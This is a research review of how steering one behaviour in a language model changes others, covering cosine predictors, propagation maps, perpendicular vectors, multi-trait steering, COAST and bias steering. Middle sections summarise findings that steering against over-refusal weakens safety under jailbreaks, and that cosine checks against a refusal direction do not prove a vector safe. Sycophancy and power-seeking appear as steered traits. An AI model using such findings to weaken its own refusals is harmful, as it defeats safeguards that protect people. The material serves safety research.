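Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours came from coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing, safety and general assistance, and included empathy, use of analogies and strictness about refusing. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair called for the behaviour and the other suppressed it. They kept a direction as a source only if steering along it reliably changed the corresponding behaviour in the intended way, which left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. All 67 behaviours remained as targets.

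Some behaviours can appear only in certain situations. For instance, a model can calm a user down only if the user is upset. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six categories, including vague requests, coding problems and complaints from angry customers.

For each source, they found the widest range of steering strengths, negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. They chose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four answers to every prompt at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than eight million scores per steered model.

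Each prompt then had 20 scores for a given target. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to them, whose slope is the change in score per unit of steering strength, and averaged the slopes over the prompts. The effect of source i on target j is

Δᵢⱼ = (width of the range of strengths for i) × (average slope for j)

If the strengths run from −0.06 to 0.06 and the average slope is 5 points per unit, the effect is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 points. To separate real effects from noise, the researchers compared each average slope with how much the slopes varied between prompts. They set the significance threshold so that at most about 5 per cent of accepted effects should be false positives.

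These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model from another family ranked a sample of answers almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93), but human ratings support the scores much less strongly. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. These ratings reached the rank correlation with the judge that the team had required, 0.70, for only four behaviours. The correlation was nearly perfect for empathy but as low as 0.30 for other behaviours.

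### Elaboration and terseness

On average, steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others, a third to a half of the pairs tested. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely. In the same model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

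A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in side effects in all three models: initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching rise together while brief and punchy answers become rarer, or the reverse. Under this pattern, each side effect is roughly the product of two numbers, one for how much the source makes the model elaborate and one for how the target's score responds to elaboration. Cho and colleagues saw something similar with prompts, where asking the model to be concise made its answers seem less expert.

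Length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the variation in effects, so longer answers are not the whole explanation. When Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicted, the main pattern became slightly stronger. But for about half of the significant effects, most of the effect lay outside this pattern. In the two Gemma models, most of the effect on core safety behaviours also lay outside it.

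In the three models, 39, 95 and 53 pairs had effects on each other with opposite signs, as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty did. These opposite signs are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both halves gave the original signs for at least 95 per cent of these pairs.

### How much the cosine explains

To test the geometry, Ong and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the effect of one behaviour on another from the cosine between their steering vectors:

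predicted Δᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

They set aside one behaviour at a time, fitted b₀ and b₁ to pairs that did not involve it, and used the line to predict how steering that behaviour would affect the others and how steering the others would affect it. They also tried variants of the cosine, such as computing it after whitening the activations or after removing a component that all the steering vectors shared.

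| Model | Variance explained by ordinary cosine | Variance explained by best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 21.5% (whitened) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.2% (whitened) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 19.4% (ordinary) |

Even the ordinary cosine did better than chance in every model. But explaining 23 per cent of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 12 per cent. The best variant also differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which variant predicts them best.

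The share explained can be higher or lower than 23 per cent. When Ong and colleagues looked only at significant effects, the ordinary cosine explained 30 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, and a version without the shared component explained 35 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. They added these analyses after the main comparison, which makes them less reliable. When they steered each behaviour at its own layer in a smaller experiment, the cosine explained nothing.

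Asymmetry only partly explains why the cosine predicts side effects poorly. By the researchers' figures, differences between the effect of i on j and that of j on i account for 35 to 41 per cent of the squared size of the effects. No symmetric measure can predict this part, but a good one could still explain around 60 per cent of the variance. The cosine explains far less, so it must also miss much of what the two effects have in common.

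Removing the component shared by all the steering vectors took away nearly all of the benefit of whitening in the Gemma models. Yet removing it from the ordinary vectors raised the variance explained in Gemma-3-12B from 0.9 to 23 per cent. The shared component may come from a confound of the kind the second view describes. Every contrast compares a prompt that calls for a behaviour with one that suppresses it, and this difference could add the same component to all the vectors, though the experiment does not show whether it did.

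Angles were more useful for predicting how much a vector disturbs other behaviours overall. A summary of each vector's cosines with the others had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 with the vector's total side effects. These correlations may be inflated, because the researchers steered less strongly with more disruptive vectors, and steering strength was also related to total side effects.

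### Following the edit through the later layers

Ong and colleagues propose the forecast rⱼ · (Wvᵢ). The matrix W, called the propagation map, estimates what the steering vector vᵢ has become by a later layer, and the probe rⱼ reads the target there. The researchers fitted the map and the probes using 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model and the judge's scores. In the earlier example where a layer rotates the activation, the forecast correctly gives +0.5 for the effect of A on B and −0.5 for the effect of B on A.

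They then treated each source as new, ranked its targets by forecast effect, from strongest decrease to strongest increase, and compared this with the measured ranking. The average rank correlations were:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
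| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar source | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Following the edit through the later layers improves the predictions but leaves most of the predictable variation unexplained. The comparison also covers only the 37 to 46 targets that the probes detected well in ordinary text. On all 67 targets, the correlations for the full method fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27, and a simpler method did slightly better in both Gemma models.

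The best method in the table finds the already measured source whose steering vector has the highest cosine with the new one, and uses that source's side effects as its prediction. So vectors that point in similar directions tend to have similar effects on other behaviours. This fits the formula α(w · v), in which nearly identical values of v give nearly identical results for any readout w. But to predict how steering one behaviour affects another, we would need to know whether the first behaviour's steering vector resembles the direction along which the model reads the second, and this does not follow from the two behaviours having similar steering vectors.

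The propagation method's forecast is most useful for telling whether a behaviour will become stronger or weaker. It got the sign right for 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the tenth of predictions with the largest forecast effects, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. But the ordinary cosine was right for 66, 75 and 67 per cent of its own top tenth, and the difference could be due to chance. A large cosine is therefore a reasonable guide to the sign of a side effect. The advantage of the propagation method is that it also covers behaviours for which no steering vector works, because it needs only a probe for the target.

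The angle is a poor guide to the largest side effects. Of the five targets chosen by angle for each source, only 25 to 34 per cent had effects in the largest tenth of those measured. Choosing the targets that had changed most under other sources raised this to 42 to 54 per cent. The target alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in effect size, while the source alone explained only 5 to 15 per cent. Some behaviours seem to change under almost any steering, whatever the angle.

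The prediction errors come more from the probes than from the map. Using the real change in activation instead of the map's estimate improved the correlation noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B. But when Ong and colleagues held out one source, fitted new readouts to the measured side effects of the others, and applied them to the real change, the correlation for the held-out source rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The right linear readout can therefore predict side effects fairly well. The probes had learned to recognise behaviours in ordinary text, and the directions that do this best are apparently not the ones that matter most for steering.

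### Near-perpendicular vectors and similar ones

Smaller studies show that cosines can fail to predict side effects in some cases. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked on 50 tasks with tools such as web search. The vectors were for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, appetite for risk and deference to the user. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, yet all five, including the one for deference, made the model ask the user for help less often, by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

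This result is less striking than it looks. Most of the vectors came from different layers, so the cosines between them mean little. The vectors for tool use and risk did come from the same layer, and had a cosine of −0.07. But Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing else. The vectors for persistence and risk mostly stopped the model from asking without making it act more. Any sufficiently disruptive vector might do this, and a comparison with random vectors would test that. The autonomy and tool-use vectors more plausibly share an effect, because both made the model take more actions of its own. However, the autonomy vector led to a mixture of running code and searching the web, while the tool-use vector led almost entirely to searching.

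*PERSONA* (2026) found a case where similarity did predict a side effect. Its vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, though by only 18 per cent as much as it increased nervousness. We would expect about 60 per cent if the model represented carelessness along the carelessness steering vector and the two scores used comparable scales. For this pair, the similarity between the vectors predicted the correct sign of the side effect but greatly overestimated its size.

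*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls cosine similarity "useful but insufficient" for predicting the effect of steering two traits at once, because even traits with highly similar vectors can interfere with each other. The effect of steering also depends on how the model behaves by default. Steering can make an agreeable model much angrier, but it can make an already talkative model only slightly more talkative.

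Geometry can also help to predict whether a vector will steer the concept it targets. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of examples point in roughly the same direction as their average. The distance between positive and negative examples seems to matter less. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak found no relation between this distance and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B (a correlation of −0.05). The first finding is also relevant to side effects, because if a vector is the average of differences that point in different directions, its angle with another vector may be weak evidence about either concept.

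### Side effects on safety-relevant behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects with established tests instead of a single list of rubrics. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to change refusal, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety and ability. By entanglement they mean joint change, which they measure over all the datasets outside the area they steered:

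entanglement = √( average of (score after steering − score before)² )

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one dataset does not change and another changes by 20 points, the entanglement is about 14 points, while the plain average is 10.

Scores for social behaviours, such as flattering the user and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, fell most, by 76 per cent in the worst case. Weakening refusals lowered performance on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with political statements, and the shift ranged from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case.

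The side effects depended on the method as well as the concept. Siu and colleagues used two methods to make Llama-3.1-8B invent fewer facts. One used the direction in which the example activations varied most, and it also made the model contradict the text in its prompt less often. The other used a difference of means, and it made such contradictions more frequent. The two methods also added their vectors at different tokens, so the directions may not be the only cause of the difference. But steering against hallucination evidently has no single side effect that one angle between concepts could predict.

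How the researchers chose the layer and strength also made a large difference. They normally rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of the side effects, but say they did not test it.

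Aggregate tests can miss side effects on concepts close to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) examined steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the examples they used to fit the vectors included refusals that the steering should preserve. They then checked whether the steered models kept their general abilities, whether they still refused harmful requests, and whether they still did so when those requests came with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

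Compliance with the harmless requests rose by 4 to 32 percentage points. General knowledge and mathematics were mostly unaffected, and the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. With jailbreaks, though, the share of safe answers fell by 5 to 30 points for every model and method.

Some of this contrast may arise because the safety rates differed before steering. Unsteered, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 97 per cent of plain harmful requests and 55 per cent of those with jailbreaks. Steering along a probe's direction reduced these rates to 87 and 25 per cent, which are similar drops in log odds, of about 1.6 and 1.3. The same change in log odds alters a percentage more when it starts near 50, as in the model of steering that Bigelow and colleagues propose. Different starting rates cannot explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, where safety rose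 slightly on plain requests but fell under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer harmful requests with jailbreaks.

The steering vector was the same with and without jailbreaks, so its angle with any other direction was also the same. That angle alone therefore cannot predict a side effect that depends on the prompt.

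### Similarity to a refusal direction

Steering a model towards a harmless trait can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A common check is to compare a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction before using it. Researchers disagree about whether this check works. Ong and colleagues cite *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) as part of that disagreement.

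Ong and colleagues did not find the relation this check depends on, in which vectors more similar to the refusal direction make the model stricter and vectors pointing the other way make it more lenient. Across sources, the correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only about 50 sources. A weak relation is still possible, but the estimates rule out a positive correlation above a limit of 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model.

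The result may not contradict studies that used other prompts. Ong and colleagues measured how strictly the models treated borderline requests and did not test jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé tested jailbreaks with five methods, one of which makes the steering vector perpendicular to an estimated refusal direction. The share of safe answers under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 percentage points with this method. In three of the four models, at least one other method did less damage, so removing the overlap was neither sufficient nor clearly the best protection. A cosine near zero with the refusal direction is no evidence that a vector is safe, though a vector that points strongly against refusal may well be dangerous.

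### Side effects and correlations in ordinary text

None of these experiments measured how often two behaviours occur together in training data. The closest substitute is Ong and colleagues' unsteered answers, which show how behaviours normally vary together. The strongest pattern in those answers explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, compared with about 64 per cent for the strongest pattern in the side effects, and the two patterns were only weakly related. In Gemma-3-4B, similarity between two behaviours' scores on unsteered text did not predict how steering one would change the other.

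This counts against the simplest version of the first view, in which strengthening a behaviour also produces whatever usually accompanies it. But it is weak evidence about the training data, because the answers came from chat models responding to a narrow set of prompts, and later training may have changed the correlations the models learned from ordinary text.

The choice of behaviours also matters. Many of the 67 concern how much an assistant explains, checks or volunteers, so elaboration unsurprisingly dominates. A list of emotions or occupations might have produced a different pattern and a different figure for the cosine. Assistant behaviours are also poorly suited to testing co-occurrence, because "initiative" is harder to count in a corpus than gender or occupation. Since the OLMo models' training text is public, researchers could repeat the experiment on them with concepts that are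 easier to count and add co-occurrence counts to the regression. If the counts predicted side effects that the cosine did not, the correlation in the training data would probably be acting through the later layers instead of through overlapping directions.

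## Does separating the directions remove the side effects?

Making steering vectors perpendicular prevents side effects only if the model reads each concept along the vector that researchers estimated for it. In the two-dimensional example with gender and occupation, steering perpendicular to occupation's direction left the occupation score unchanged only if later layers read occupation along that direction. With the other readout, it created a side effect that the original gender vector did not have.

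### Features that look separate

Another way to separate concepts is to look for features that each respond to only one of them. Mueller and colleagues tested whether such features also control only one concept. They used a random grammar to generate 382,459 English sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could adjust how strongly two concepts were correlated, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science.

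The researchers ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. Only the autoencoders' training data changed between conditions. The language models stayed frozen, so the experiment can't show what happens when a language model itself learns from correlated text. It tests the concern raised in the second view that correlated examples make separate features harder to find.

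By the usual measures, the autoencoders separated the concepts well. Most features responded to a single concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over several features, usually about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might change its concept too little but would not affect the others.

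To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe at the model's last layer measured how much the log odds of every value changed. They then computed two scores:

selectivity = (change in the target) / (sum of changes in other concepts)
independence = (change in a concept from its own feature) / (sum of changes in it from other concepts' features)

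All changes count as positive, and both scores leave out other values of the same concept. A selectivity below 1 means that the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. The average selectivity was below 1 in every condition:

| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
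| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K, which keeps only the most active features | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The sum covers about eight other values, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that the others changed on average about 40 per cent as much as the target. Independence was similarly low, between 0.23 and 0.76. Some individual features were much more selective, scoring as high as 1.29.

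Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in two, so correlated examples don't seem to be the main cause of these side effects. Xenos and colleagues found that skewed examples badly contaminated a difference of means, but an autoencoder doesn't compare two labelled groups, so it may be less vulnerable to confounds. How the researchers chose the features may matter more. They selected features that detect a concept, and Arad and colleagues found that such features often don't control the output.

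Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variance. For example, if one feature raises the log odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 3, steering both raises "positive" by 4. The features do not interact, but steering the first to raise "science" still has the side effect of raising "positive".

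We would expect this additivity if each effect were α(w · v) with a fixed readout w. The later layers may still determine w, but in this experiment they did not combine the two edits in a complicated way. The side effects came from what each feature did on its own, so a lack of interaction between two features is no evidence that either can be steered selectively.

### Perpendicular steering vectors

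Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, estimated steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama-3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The vectors overlapped substantially, and the researchers tried five ways of reducing the overlap, including one that adjusts all the vectors together and doesn't depend on their order. In Llama, this brought the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors below 10⁻⁸ in absolute value, while the vectors kept 83 to 94 per cent of their original signal.

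They steered each trait up and down, gave the models interview-style personality questions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The effects below are the differences between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B, so the largest possible value is 4:

| Trait steered | Effect on that trait, original vectors | Effect on that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular vectors |
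|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Removing the overlap between the directions reduced the side effects only slightly. The average size of the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. Steering Llama towards openness with the perpendicular vector still raised extraversion by 3.0, agreeableness by 2.7 and conscientiousness by 1.9. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model moves along a broad social axis rather than one trait at a time.

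The perpendicular vectors were still close to the originals, which may be why they had similar effects. Most of the overlap between the original vectors and the model's readouts of the other traits could have survived the adjustment. The judge could also have exaggerated the side effects if it rated pleasant, articulate answers higher on every desirable trait. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the coupling to correlations in the training data but did not measure any such correlations.

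Separating the vectors also seems to have made the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down, although the baseline figures come from an earlier experiment. With another method, which removed overlaps one vector at a time, steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0. At least one vector from this method pointed exactly opposite to the original, so an arbitrary choice of sign in the algorithm may have caused the reversal.

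These results agree with those of Hahm and colleagues, who projected fictitious characters' second traits out of the steering vectors and found that the traits still appeared. In that experiment, unlike this one, the researchers knew that the training documents linked the traits.

### Steering several traits at once

Overlap has a more predictable effect when a developer adds two steering vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones. If all the vectors have length 1, adding "concise" to "expert" leaves 55 per cent of the intended push along each, while adding "casual" to "empathetic" gives 146 per cent. The negative cosine fits the finding by Cho and colleagues that asking models to be concise made their answers seem less expert.

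*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes two changes to ordinary steering. The first is to set a trait to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. The edit measures how far the activation already lies along the trait's vector and adds only what is missing. But setting a second trait can disturb the first. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0), with the same gender and occupation directions as before. Setting gender to 1 moves it to (1, 0). Setting occupation to 1 then moves it to (1.24, 0.32), which raises gender to 1.24.

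The second change prevents this. The researchers express the activation as a number of units of each trait vector, plus a remainder, and set those numbers. In the example, one unit of each gives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), whichever trait they set first. The readouts that recover these amounts are (1, −0.75) for gender and (0, 1.25) for occupation, as in the earlier example. The method changes only how the researchers measure the traits, so adding one unit of the gender vector would still be the same edit, with the same side effects.

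Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat with two-option questions about traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The score for a trait is the model's preference for the answer that shows it. They measured sensitivity, which is how much this score varies (its standard deviation) as they change the steering strength of a second trait:

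| Method | Average over strongly overlapping pairs (mean cosine 0.76) | Wealth-seeking, with short-sightedness as second trait (cosine 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting levels, measured trait first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting levels, measured trait last | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Setting levels in separated coordinates | 0.83 | 0.22 |

For the overlapping pairs, the full method reduced sensitivity by 45 per cent. It also roughly doubled the range over which steering could move one trait while the other was also being steered, from 1.6–1.8 to 3.2–3.5. But setting levels without separating the coordinates already gave a range of 3.0–3.2. Sensitivity without separation, averaged over the two orders, was 0.67, lower than with separation. Separating the coordinates made the result independent of the order but did not reduce the interference overall.

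The last column supports this reading. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness hardly overlap, so there was almost nothing to separate, yet sensitivity still fell by about 60 per cent. Most of the gain probably comes from setting a level instead of adding a fixed amount.

Considerable interference can remain between two traits that developers do want to separate, such as warmth and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 per cent, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0 per cent, while the new method raised it to 43.0 per cent. Sycophancy was 51.5 per cent in both cases. Few of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and Ogasawara and colleagues think that many examples showed both traits. If so, the two vectors contain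 the same confound, and changing coordinates cannot supply the missing examples of warmth without sycophancy.

Vectors that are nearly perpendicular from the start can also be hard to combine. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four Llama and Qwen models to answer English questions briefly and in another language. The language and conciseness vectors had cosines close to zero at most depths. Each vector worked on its own, and the researchers added each one at the layer position that suited it. They scored the combination on whether the answer was in the right language, how much shorter it was and whether it was still relevant. Its average score was generally lower than the score from prompting the model for a brief answer in that language, and the results varied widely between languages.

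The output could be rough, even in an answer that they list as a success. When asked how vaccines protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is, Llama-3.1-8B replied with ten words of ungrammatical German that did not mention herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues suspect a slight positive overlap between the two vectors at late layers, but this can be at most part of the explanation, because they added the vectors at early and middle layers. The conciseness score also counts tokens, so an equally brief answer may score lower in a language that needs more tokens to say the same thing. Prompting is also a strong competitor, so scoring below it doesn't prove that the vectors interfere. The result does show that a cosine near zero is not enough to make a combination reliable.

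Separating the directions can also fail because the first edit changes the activations that the second one acts on. In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues address this by retraining the probe for each new personality trait on activations already shifted by the edits for earlier traits. This targets the interaction between edits rather than the angle between the original vectors.

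### Weighting changes by how activations vary

Instead of separating particular pairs of concepts, a developer can look for the edit that disturbs all other concepts least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call their method for this COAST. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. If another concept has direction f, steering changes its score by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging it over all other concepts gives

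damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of the matrices ffᵀ. COAST minimises the damage under two conditions. The steered activation must keep length 1, and d · x must equal a chosen value α, which sets how strongly the edit steers.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts from which to compute Σ, so Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second moment of the activations on ordinary text, the average of hhᵀ. If an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is, this matrix gives more weight to concepts that are often or strongly active. It also reflects which concepts are active together, so correlations in the text directly affect the calculation.

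In a three-dimensional example of the weighting, the target direction d is (1, 0, 0), the original activation is (0, 1, 0), and the edited activation x must satisfy d · x = 0.6. If every direction counts equally, the best edit rotates the activation straight towards the target and ends at (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a concept along the third axis tends to accompany the target, Σ might have ones on its diagonal and 0.5 in the two entries linking the first and third axes. The straight rotation then has a damage of 0.40. COAST's edit also moves the activation against the accompanying concept, ending at approximately (0.6, 0.77, −0.23), which reduces the damage to 0.33.

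This assumes that the model reads each concept along its own direction f, an assumption that failed in the opening example. The formula also gives little weight to movement in directions along which activations rarely vary. A small change in such a direction could still greatly affect a later layer. A large one may take the model outside its normal range, as Shih and colleagues found with strong steering vectors.

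Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their damage measure predicts how much general ability a model loses. They steered Qwen2.5-14B with COAST and by plain addition, at various strengths, and measured accuracy on six short benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. On each benchmark, the correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9. But stronger steering increases almost any measure of change and tends to lower accuracy, so the ordinary distance between h and x might have predicted the loss just as well. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that weighting by Σ is useful.

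COAST's benchmark accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of plain addition at the same level of steering success. A better test of the weighting is to compare it with the straight rotation, known as Slerp, which also preserves the activation's length but treats all directions equally. Averaged over steering strengths and the six benchmarks, accuracy was almost the same:

| Model | Slerp | COAST |
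|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

Most of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length. However, COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp on grade-school mathematics in all four models, so the weighting may help with some tasks. These benchmarks measure general ability, and a method could preserve that while changing concepts close to the target.

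### Steering against gender and social bias

Steering against stereotypes has an additional problem, because an average can improve while individual occupations get worse. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, studied models that take both images and text. They showed a model a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" For each occupation o, they computed

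Δ(o) = (share of answers that fit the stereotype) − (share of answers that go against it)

The stereotype gap is the average of Δ(o), weighted by how many examples each occupation has. The per-occupation bias is the average absolute value of Δ(o). If a model always picks the man as both the doctor and the nurse, the two values of Δ cancel, so the stereotype gap is zero, but the per-occupation bias is 100 per cent.

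They compared ordinary difference-of-means steering, with a vector from stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples, with their own method, Direct Steering Optimization (DSO). The results for Gemma-3-12B were:

| Gemma-3-12B | Stereotype gap | Per-occupation bias | Accuracy when only one person has the job | Accuracy on a general image-and-text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.3% | 26.5% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
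| Difference of means | 8.2% | 30.9% | 90.3% | 36.3% |
| DSO | 10.0% | 15.0% | 95.4% | 47.3% |

Difference-of-means steering more than halved the stereotype gap but increased the per-occupation bias. A uniform shift would have this effect. Suppose Δ is 30 per cent for one occupation and zero for two others. Lowering all three by 15 percentage points halves the size of the stereotype gap, from 10 to −5 per cent, but raises the per-occupation bias from 10 to 15 per cent.

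The increase in Gemma-3-12B is somewhat uncertain, because both bias figures have standard errors of nearly 2 points. Per-occupation bias also rose in three of the other four image-and-text models, most clearly in Llama 11B, where it went from 30.2 to 37.2 per cent. Llama 11B's stereotype gap also grew, so the vector steered that model the wrong way.

The same kind of steering reduced both measures in three text-only models that had to decide whom a pronoun referred to. The two measures were almost equal in each model before steering, which suggests that nearly all occupations leaned towards the stereotype. A uniform shift can then reduce the bias for all of them, if it is not too large.

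DSO uses reinforcement learning to find an edit that reduces the bias in each occupation. It rewards the model for answering against its more common choice for that occupation and penalises it for repeating that choice. The method also limits how far the model's outputs move from the originals and encourages edits to only a few neurons. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it can have side effects too. At full strength in the text-only Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced per-occupation bias from 60.4 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of "don't know" answers to questions with a clear answer rose from 13.6 to 45.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images, a strength of 0.2 reduced the bias from 25.8 to 15.4 per cent and lowered accuracy at identifying the person with the job by less than a point. Full strength reduced the bias to 8.7 per cent but lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

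*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also found that the effects of demographic edits varied by occupation. Removing features related to race made a model's predictions much more even across groups for engineers and sheriffs, but slightly less even for counsellors. Removing features related to gender had almost no effect for nearly all occupations. A single "race" or "gender" direction may therefore be too coarse to correct associations that differ from job to job.

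A feature's label can also mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) shows that strengthening a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised a model's overall score on BBQ, a test of social bias, while strengthening "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered it. The first feature may mostly detect discussions of gender bias, so strengthening it could make gender more prominent in the model's reasoning.

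Measured benefits may also depend on the benchmark. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed vectors for eight kinds of social bias from part of BBQ and tuned them on the same test. Scores improved by an average of 12.8 per cent on BBQ, 8.3 per cent on a second test and 1 per cent on a third. The vectors may partly capture the style of BBQ's questions, as the second view would predict, but the tests also define bias differently, which could explain some of the gap. The vectors harmed general knowledge less than the three other methods the researchers tried.

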